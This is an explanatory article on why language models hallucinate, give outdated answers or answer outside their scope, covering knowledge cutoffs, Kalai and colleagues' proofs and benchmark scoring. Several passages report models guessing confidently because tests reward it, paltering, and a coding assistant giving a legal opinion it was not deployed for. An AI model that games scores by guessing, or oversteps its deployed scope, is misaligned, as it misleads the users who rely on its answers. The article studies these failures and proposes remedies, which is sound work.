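# Hallucinated, outdated and out-of-scope answers from language models relying on training-time knowledge

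## What a model knows from training, and three ways its answers go wrong

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When an assistant answers a question without looking anything up, the facts in its reply come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can state from its weights alone, without any document supplied to it. This knowledge is often good enough for everyday questions, but it has gaps and ends at a certain date, and the wording of an answer seldom shows whether the model's knowledge covered the question.

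### How facts get into the weights

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, a developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to each token that actually came next. This raises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole corpus. The model learns facts through the same process. It treats "What is the capital of France?" as a passage to continue, and p(answer | question) is high for "Paris" because of the text it was trained on. According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), all of the model's knowledge takes the form of statistical associations between tokens, and the model acquires most of it in pretraining.

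Post-training then turns a model that continues text into an assistant, typically by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. It changes how the model answers more than which facts it can draw on. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a research review, reports that later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts) adds new facts slowly and may mainly teach the model to use what it already learned in pretraining.

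In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how a small model learns facts during training. They invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer, and trained a model of 44 million parameters on biographies written from varied sentence templates. They tested the model on templates it had not seen for that person, so memorising sentences would not help. The model learned in three phases. It first picked up general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its performance then stalled at the best score possible without information about any individual, and the stall lasted longer when there were more people. Finally, it began to link particular names to particular attributes.

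During the stall, the network was forming the circuit needed for recall. Earlier work had described roughly how this circuit works. An early attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, combines the pieces of a name. The feed-forward layers then act like a database with the name as the key. A late attention layer selects from their output the attribute that the sentence requires.

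The model began giving confident wrong answers about people who weren't in its training data at the same time as it began answering correctly about those who were. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that in current models such errors may simply accompany accurate recall. Their 44-million-parameter model, trained on biographies of invented people, is very different from a commercial assistant, although the earlier studies they build on found that small models trained on such biographies store facts much as large ones do.

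Real text also covers facts far less evenly than a set of made-up biographies does. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a roughly linear relationship between how often a fact occurs in the training text and how likely the model is to recall it, which appeared early in training. Models learn famous facts quickly but may learn almost nothing about a software library with forty users. A model may also be able to use a fact in one way but not another. *The Future of Facts* cites work in which fine-tuning a model on "A is B" did not teach it "B is A", and its own experiments show that the abilities to produce a fact and to recognise it emerge at different points in training. A developer also cannot open the weights and correct an entry, because each fact is tangled up with linguistic patterns across billions of parameters, as Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues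 (2025) point out in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*.

### The knowledge cutoff

Training a finished model on new facts damages its knowledge of old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their finished model on new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back in repaired only part of the loss. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) say major updates are rare because of this risk and because retraining large models is impractical. Each release therefore has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data.

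The gap between a model's training cutoff and its release has become short. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same cutoff for all four of the company's latest models, and OpenAI's *Compare models* page lists 18 May 2026 for its most capable model. So by December 2026, even the newest assistants lacked about half a year of events, software releases and court rulings, and their knowledge becomes more outdated for as long as people use them.

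A single cutoff date also doesn't fully describe what a model knows. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) defines the cutoff as the point up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", a looser definition than the usual one. Anthropic gives its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 a knowledge cutoff of February 2025, but lists its training data as running to July 2025 in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. The model therefore has some knowledge of the five months in between, but less than it has of earlier periods.

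*Dated Data* (2024) distinguished the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff for a given resource, such as Wikipedia or a tax code, and found that the two were often far apart. One reason is that new web crawls contain many old pages. Another is that deduplication filters miss old versions of a document. Someone who takes tax advice from a model with a reported cutoff of 2023 may get the rules of 2022.

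Pęzik and colleagues used questions about news events to test where models' knowledge drops off. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, checked them by hand and kept the 1,713 whose answers nobody could have predicted. A language model then graded each tested model's answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm found the dates at which the average score dropped. Grok-4's scores dropped in late 2024, which matched the cutoff xAI had declared. OpenAI had declared a July 2024 cutoff for GPT-OSS-120B, but its scores dropped from September 2023. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, and were middling in between. The models' own answers about their cutoffs were unreliable. Grok-4 gave a date a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

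### Closed-book answers and supplied documents

An answer is closed-book when the model produces it without search, retrieval or a supplied document. The alternative is retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents at the time of the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model bases its answer on them. Someone can then update the knowledge behind an answer by changing a document.

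In practice, a model with a search tool can mix what it finds with what it learned in training, and a fluent sentence looks the same whichever source it came from. Some researchers have tried to separate the two. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events, so the models can't link facts to names and have to get the facts from the supplied evidence. Zhao and colleagues keep facts partly in an external database and train the model to look them up. Ordinary assistants have no such separation, and they don't always search when they should. Pęzik and colleagues note that a model may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date, or may get incomplete results when it does search.

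### One developer, three failures

Suppose a developer using pandas, a Python library for tables of data, asks a coding assistant for an add-on that cleans up messy columns. The assistant, which has no search tool, recommends a package called pandas-pro and gives the command to install version 9.4.1, but no such package exists. This is a hallucination, a plausible but false or unsupported statement presented as fact. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of models in long conversations, uses the name pandas-pro to illustrate this kind of error.

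The developer gets an error message, asks again, and receives the name of a real package with a specific version number. That version was current when the training data ended, but the package's maintainers have since found a security hole in it and released a fix. This mistake is harder to notice than the first because the installation succeeds, so nothing prompts anyone to check. An answer like this is stale, meaning that it was once correct, or once good advice, but something newer has superseded it.

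Medicine and workplace safety have the same problem. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action. It answered from older, less protective American standards, with no sign of doubt. That level has been the EU's biological limit since February 2024, but the researchers estimate that the model's knowledge ended in October 2023.

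The developer then asks whether the company may sell a product that contains the package without publishing its own source code, and the assistant says yes. But the assistant was deployed only to help with code, and the correct answer depends on the exact licence, how the product uses the package and perhaps the country. This is an out-of-scope answer, meaning an answer to a question that the model cannot answer reliably or was not deployed to answer. Even if the "yes" is correct, the assistant should not have given it, so checking it against the facts would not necessarily expose the failure.

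A single answer can combine these faults. For example, a coding assistant may give a legal opinion that cites an invented case and a repealed statute.

### What counts as a hallucination

Whether the outdated version number is also a hallucination depends on the definition. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, whatever their cause. It even includes miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) is equally broad, listing "temporal disorientation" among the types of hallucination and outdated training data among the causes.

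Fan and colleagues define hallucination differently, as output that neither the model's parametric knowledge nor the documents in its context support. They treat stale training data, bad search results and faulty reasoning as separate failures, because these involve different abilities and need separate tests. By this definition, an invented package is a hallucination, but the old version number is not, because the training data supported it. A miscounted letter looks more like faulty reasoning.

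Kalai and colleagues argue that their mathematical results on how often a model must err after pretraining also cover this rival definition. Their argument assumes that every statement in the training data is true, so no false output can have support in the data and the two definitions pick out the same errors. The assumption fails for stale facts, which were true when someone wrote them but are false when the model repeats them. An outdated recommendation can fall outside both definitions. "Install version 2.1" asserts nothing false, since version 2.1 exists and will install, but following it can still leave the developer with a security hole.

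The choice of definition affects what a published score means. A model that perfectly recalls an old corpus could do very well on a test like Fan and colleagues' while repeatedly recommending insecure software. Their definition is also hard to apply in practice, because outsiders can rarely check what was in the training data. But it separates two problems that need different treatment, so it is better to use "staleness" for outdated claims and "hallucination" for claims that never had support.

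Other writers dislike the word "hallucination" itself. A human hallucination is a false perception, and a text model perceives nothing, as Kalai and colleagues concede. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, called for a more precise metaphor. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* prefers the psychiatric term "confabulation" because it means a fabricated but plausible account that somebody gives without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) also argues that the models' errors are closer to confabulation than to hallucination, and that the term gives researchers a more flexible way to measure them.

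*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" in a narrower, testable sense, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right protein variant as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a neighbouring one. The term excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because they were in its training data. It would also exclude most outdated answers, which suggests that asking the same question ten times is a poor way to find them.

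"Bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adopts the word because "hallucination" leaves out behaviors such as paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. It also reports that training on human ratings is associated with more of this indifference. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* rejects all three words because they presuppose perception, belief or motive in a system that has none. The complaint is fair as far as it goes, but "hallucination" is now the established term, and uncertainty about which errors it covers causes more trouble in practice than the mental states it implies.

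### Abstention and calibration

In two of the three exchanges, the assistant could have done better by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. The drawback is false abstention, where the model declines a question it could have answered correctly.

Pęzik and colleagues told every model to answer "I don't know" to news questions if it did not know. On events after its last drop in knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions, GPT-OSS-120B declined 32%, and Google's small Gemma 3-4B declined 13%. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3-4B answered most of the questions, and most of their answers were wrong. But Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 29% of the questions about events before February 2023, the period it covered best, and it could presumably have answered some of them.

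Counting only correct answers doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones, so Anthropic marks each answer on a closed-book test as right, wrong or declined. On that test, Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, gave more right answers than its predecessor and slightly more wrong ones.

A model needs a usable measure of its own uncertainty to abstain at the right moments. Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A calibrated model can still be wrong often, but its confidence provides a number on which to set a threshold. For example, an assistant could recommend a package when its confidence is above 90% and otherwise reply that it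 has none to recommend.

A model's low confidence is some signal that it may be hallucinating. Zucchet and colleagues' model was overconfident about people absent from its training data, but still less confident about them than about people it was trained on. This signal would help much less with the outdated package, because the training data justified high confidence in that answer. It has no bearing on whether a coding assistant should be interpreting licences.

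## The birthday question: a statistical account of why models guess

In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Kalai's birthday. The prompt asked for the day and month only if the model knew them. Over three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

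The three different dates suggest that the model had not learned Kalai's birthday and guessed each time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the September 2025 preprint that opens with this test, explains such guesses in two steps. Pretraining produces a model that makes up facts, even if everything in the training text is true. Post-training could then teach the model to say "I don't know", but the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. *Nature* published a version of the paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the argument and adds experiments on four commercial models.

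### Writing an answer is harder than judging one

Pretraining aims to produce a model whose probabilities match those of the whole body of text that the training documents came from. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does this reasonably well will also produce falsehoods. A model could avoid errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by reciting documents from an error-free training set, but neither approach would match those probabilities well.

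Their proof compares two tasks. One is generating text. The other, which they call Is-It-Valid, is a yes/no test in which a classifier sees a plausible string and has to label it as valid or as an error. Half the test items are valid strings from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model can take this test without extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every string. It counts as answering "valid" when that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The two tasks are then linked by a bound:

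err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the model's error rate, the probability that a string it generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model gets wrong when it serves as the classifier.
- V is the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. A birthday in a fixed format has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny.
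- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and add up those probabilities. Then add up the probabilities that the training distribution gives to the same strings. δ is the difference between the two totals, ignoring its sign.

The bound holds because the classifier can fail in only two ways, by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid answer, and both raise the generator's error rate. When the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability of more than 1/|E|, while the test includes it with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

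The classifier may also reject a valid string because the model gave it too little probability. Suppose that 30% of the training distribution's probability lies on strings that the model rates at or below the threshold. A calibrated model puts about 30% of its own probability on those same strings. The valid ones hold very little of it, at most |V|/|E| in total, since each holds no more than 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% therefore falls on errors.

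The smallest possible case is one person whose birthday is missing from the training data. A model that must name a date can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It gets the entire valid half of the test wrong, so err_iiv is 1/2, and δ is zero because no date passes the threshold. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the actual error rate of a guess among 365 dates to one decimal place.

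The bound is much lower for other kinds of text. A classifier can learn to spot misspellings from examples, whereas birthdays have no pattern to learn, so err_iiv is small for spelling, and language models do spell well. Errors also arise when the type of model is unsuited to the task. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers often used trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. A trigram model makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after the same sentence beginning with "He", because both end in "out of". It will get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

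Miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is the same kind of error as the trigram case, because DeepSeek-V3 processes the word as chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out before answering, then counts correctly.

This argument depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the strings above the threshold, multiplying those probabilities by a common factor would lower the training loss. δ is exactly the slope of the loss with respect to that factor, so training can keep lowering the loss this way until δ is close to zero. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which fits this account.

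### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues replace err_iiv with the singleton rate, sr, which one could calculate from the training data. It is the number of prompts that appear there exactly once with a real answer, divided by N, the total number of training examples.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. If eight of ten sentences about birthdays give Einstein's and the other two each give a different person's, two of the three people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 2/10.

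The idea comes from Alan Turing, who found that the share of a sample made up of things seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. If 20 of the 100 birds a birdwatcher has recorded are the only ones of their species so far, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if the singleton rate is 0.2, about a fifth of birthday questions from the same distribution will be about people missing from the training data. The text that the training data was drawn from gives dates for these people, so a calibrated model does too, but it has to make them up.

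Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a version of this result, without prompts and without "I don't know" as a possible answer. The version with both, which is Theorem 2 in the preprint and Theorem 3 in *Nature*, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to prompt c, and min is the smallest such number across prompts. For birthdays that number is 364, so the second term is 0.0055. If sr = 0.2 and δ = 0, then with a million training examples the third term is 0.118 and the bound is about 0.08. With a hundred million examples, the third term falls to 0.015 and the bound rises to 0.18. With a hundred thousand, the third term exceeds the singleton rate, so the bound is negative and tells us nothing about the error rate.

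The theorem also shows that, with a hundred million examples, an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 0.20. In this simplified setting, the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is therefore close to the singleton rate.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is a fair approximation for a large corpus, although the exact minimum is a little lower. Both percentages also weight people by how often text mentions them, which the summary leaves out. If each person counted equally, the share of birthdays that a model gets wrong could be far higher, because most people hardly appear in text.

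The singleton rate explains some hallucinations better than others. Training text names capital cities so often that their singleton rate is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Obituaries and the minutes of town meetings are full of facts that appear only once. The rate is worse at explaining invented references to books and articles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Real references turn up on personal pages, in CVs and on publication servers, so few of them should be singletons.

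Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. That may well be right, but this explanation replaces a quantity we can count with one that is much harder to measure.

Vempala, one of the four authors, described the work in a talk as "entirely theoretical", and testing it on a commercial model would require access to the training data. Miao and Kearns (2026) tested the relationship in simulations instead. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that they varied how much of the training data was novel, and that hallucination changed as the 2023 theory predicted. The mechanism therefore works in controlled conditions, but it is still unknown how much of a real assistant's error rate it accounts for.

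### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several writers, including Xu and colleagues in 2024, have argued that hallucination is inevitable. In one sense this is trivial because, as Kalai and Vempala note, a model that gives every string some positive probability will eventually produce a false one. The interesting question is how often. Computational hardness is a more serious reason. Kalai and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues for the finding that AI systems err on computationally hard problems. For example, no amount of training will let a model decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key, so a model that always offers a decryption will nearly always be wrong.

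Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. "I don't know" is a valid answer to the decryption question. They describe a system that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. This system never hallucinates, and it is consistent with the theorem because its δ is large. The training text is full of dates and names, and the system hardly ever produces any.

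δ compares the distribution of a model's output with that of its training text, not the model's confidence with its results. A model that abstains on unfamiliar birthdays departs from its training text and so has a large δ, but it can still judge accurately how likely each candidate answer is to be right. The *Nature* version's statement that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated" refers to calibration as measured by δ, as does the reply, which makes calibration sound like a bad thing.

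The calculator with a database shows that a system can avoid hallucinating altogether, but hardly anyone would want to use such a limited system. It is harder to establish whether a model can avoid hallucinating and still be broadly useful. Earlier theoretical work showed that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces invalid strings or fails to cover the full range of valid ones.

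Two theoretical papers from 2026 sharpen this account. *Innovation* (2026) defines a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data, and proves that the model must hallucinate at a comparable rate. In this framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never innovating. The result also rules out eliminating hallucination by adding training data. One form of Kalai and Vempala's older bound might have suggested this was possible, because it becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough.

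*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that breadth can't always be traded for less hallucination. For any hallucination rate above zero, there are collections of languages (here, sets of strings) for which no algorithm can get below that rate, however narrow its output. For the same collections, tolerating more hallucination doesn't increase breadth either.

These theorems concern abstract languages and give no figure for any actual chatbot. They are compatible with Kalai and colleagues' reply, because a model that answers "I don't know" is not innovating. Despite the word "inevitable", both sides agree that a model can avoid falsehoods by asserting less. How much it has to leave out is still an open question, and depends on how well it can tell a guess from something it learned.

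### Why guessing survives post-training

If abstaining solves the problem in principle, post-training should be able to teach it. The second half of the argument explains why it has not fully done so. Most tests of language models use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues give an example in OpenAI's summary of the paper: a model that does not know someone's birthday and guesses 10 September has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while abstaining guarantees zero.

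Every binary grader scores an abstention as zero and some other response as one. Since there are finitely many responses, at least one of them must have a positive chance of being right, and giving that response has an expected score above zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes. This also applies to a model with a search tool when the search finds no answer.

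To find out how common such grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards in 2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. They included SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The exception was WildBench, in which another model grades replies to real user chats on a scale of 1 to 10. Even under its grading instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations would get a 5 or 6.

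The researchers also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. On a leaderboard that shows only accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher despite giving far more wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it declined more questions. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's stayed at about 20%.

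As The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* observed, the idea that models guess because tests reward guessing was not new, but the claim that changing the tests could fix it was. That claim requires both that tests reward guessing and that benchmark scores influence developers' choices of data, training methods and finished models enough to outweigh their wish to sell a reliable product.

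Kalai and colleagues assert that developers effectively optimise for these scores throughout development, which is plausible, but they don't measure it. But in their own example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, so developers can evidently resist the pressure to maximise scores.

### Charging for wrong answers

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. The prompt would set a confidence target t, for example 75%, and instruct the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

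Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer and t = 0.75. A wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so the expected score from answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain and score zero. If t were 0.5, a wrong answer would lose 1 point and the expected score would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should answer. In general, the expected score from answering with confidence p is p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. When t = 0, wrong answers carry no penalty and the rule becomes ordinary binary grading.

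The preprint has a misprint here. It gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds instead of three-quarters. A model that is 70% sure would then gain by answering, when the rule is supposed to make it abstain. The *Nature* version has the correct value of 3. Its experiments mostly use an equivalent form of the rule that is easier to explain, in which errors score 0 and an abstention earns t points. If abstaining earns 75% of the points for a correct answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

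Several national exams in India penalise wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better under some settings and a bold one under others, and developers can disagree about which setting is fair. If the prompt states it, the best policy for every confidence target t is to answer when the probability of being correct is above t and abstain when it is below. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. (The preprint's definition reverses the inequality, so that the model abstains when it is *more* confident than the target.) An evaluator can check for it by running the same questions at several values of t and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

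The second part of the proposal is to apply the rule to the benchmarks people already watch. A separate hallucination test has little influence if doing well on it makes a developer rank lower on ten other leaderboards.

### What happened when researchers tried it

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models. They wanted to know whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. The model gives the first answer if they agree and otherwise abstains, so the safeguard would have caught the three conflicting birthdays.

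| Model | Share correct, ordinary prompt | Same, with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score under the penalty, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. The gain in score comes mostly from applying the penalty rather than from telling the model about it. When the researchers applied the same penalty of 1 without mentioning it in the prompt, the safeguard helped even more, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

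The safeguard also improved scores when the stated penalty was zero, but that condition used a different version, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. So the experiment is clearer evidence for penalising errors than for stating the penalty.

When the prompt stated the penalty for a mistake, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they were still badly overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

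*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models, warns that a rise in abstention is weak evidence that a model is following a stated threshold. A prompt that mentions the option of abstaining can make a model abstain more whatever the threshold, and an evaluator who counts only abstentions can't distinguish this from compliance. The earlier work it reviews supports this, since stating the stakes changed abstention less than maximising the score would require, or not at all, while explicit instructions and answer options changed it a lot.

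Training on the rule has not reliably fixed this. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained with Kalai and colleagues' exact wording and a random t for each question. The model hallucinated less as training went on, but changing t afterwards barely affected its rates of refusal and hallucination. It had apparently learned one general level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a different training method to avoid this failure.

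Behavioural calibration is a clear target, but stating the rule is not enough to make models reach it. Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead, by extracting a confidence estimate and suppressing answers whose confidence is below t. This improved results in work that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites.

### Whether anyone would want a model that declines

A commercial objection to the whole programme is that people who ask a chatbot a question want an answer, so a product that declined 63% of questions, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA, might lose users to a rival that guesses. The same data suggest that most of the extra answers those users got would be wrong. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to guess, it answered an additional 61.7% of the questions. Its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9, which means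 only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

That is a terrible trade for someone checking a drug dose, but it may be fine for someone trying to remember the name of a film, because a wrong suggestion does no harm and the right one is easy to recognise. SimpleQA's questions are also much harder than most everyday ones, so an equally cautious model would decline far less often in normal use.

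A stated confidence threshold would in principle let one model serve both people, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify one in their prompts. In practice, the developer would have to choose a threshold for them or infer it from the question, and commercial pressure would again influence the default. Kalai and colleagues' scheme also treats all errors on a question as equally bad, which suits a quiz better than a conversation. Scoring responses only as right, wrong or declined ignores an assistant's other options, such as hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the user meant.

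The safeguard in the *Nature* experiment also adds cost, because it needs two answers and a comparison for every question. The whole experiment cost $2,779, or roughly three cents per question in each of the five prompting conditions. That would be negligible for a law firm but significant for a free service with hundreds of millions of users, especially for questions that the model gets right the first time. However, models can abstain without this particular safeguard and its cost. Without any such procedure, GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions it could not answer.

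### Have the benchmarks changed?

Some evaluations have moved towards the scoring that Kalai and colleagues wanted. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence. AA-Omniscience, a newer benchmark of factual knowledge, also penalises errors. But these are separate hallucination measures, which Kalai and colleagues considered insufficient in their 2025 preprint.

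The established benchmarks have changed much less. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found in September 2026 that four of the most widely used, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, still gave no credit for abstaining. On MMLU, which has four options per question, a blind guess earns an average of 0.25 points and "I don't know" earns none. All four are old, and the strongest models have little room to improve on them, so their grading probably matters less for the newest assistants than it did for earlier ones.

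Tests of agents, which carry out tasks instead of answering questions, have the same bias and are now more relevant. An agent that lacks information can stop and ask or guess and carry on. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that most current scoring makes guessing at least as good a strategy as asking. In one part of the AgentBench benchmark, the grader checks only the final state of a database, so an agent that invents a record number and happens to be right gets the same score as one that looked it up. Outside a test, an agent that guesses will eventually change the wrong record.

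*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 4 December 2026) reports on Humanity's First Exam, a new Google DeepMind test that measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. Requiring repeated success means a lucky guess helps much less, since a model that picks a random birthday will almost never pick the right one twice. But abstaining still doesn't improve a model's score unless the grader also scores "I don't know" higher than a wrong answer.

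## AA-Omniscience: measuring what models know and whether they admit ignorance

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test of factual knowledge that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, released it in November 2025, two months after Kalai and colleagues argued that most benchmarks reward guessing. Each model gets three figures, which often produce different rankings. One of them, the "hallucination rate", is easy to misread without knowing what it is a share of.

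### Questions and grading

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025) generated the questions with an automated system that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. The system took facts from official documentation and other authoritative sources and wrote questions with short, exact answers such as a name, a date or a number.

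It then revised or discarded questions that were ambiguous or made sense only to someone with the source open. For example, "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" became a question about which JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard.

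The prompt tells the model to give only the answer, and to say it doesn't know rather than answer incorrectly. A second model sorts the replies into four classes. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that expresses uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted.

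The grading is strict about version numbers. If a feature first appeared in version 1.5.0 of NumPy, a Python library, the reply "1.5" is incorrect and so counts as a hallucination, although few people would call it one.

### Three measures

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the questions not attempted. The three measures are:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
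- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The index uses Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a penalty of 1, except that the prompt doesn't include the penalty.

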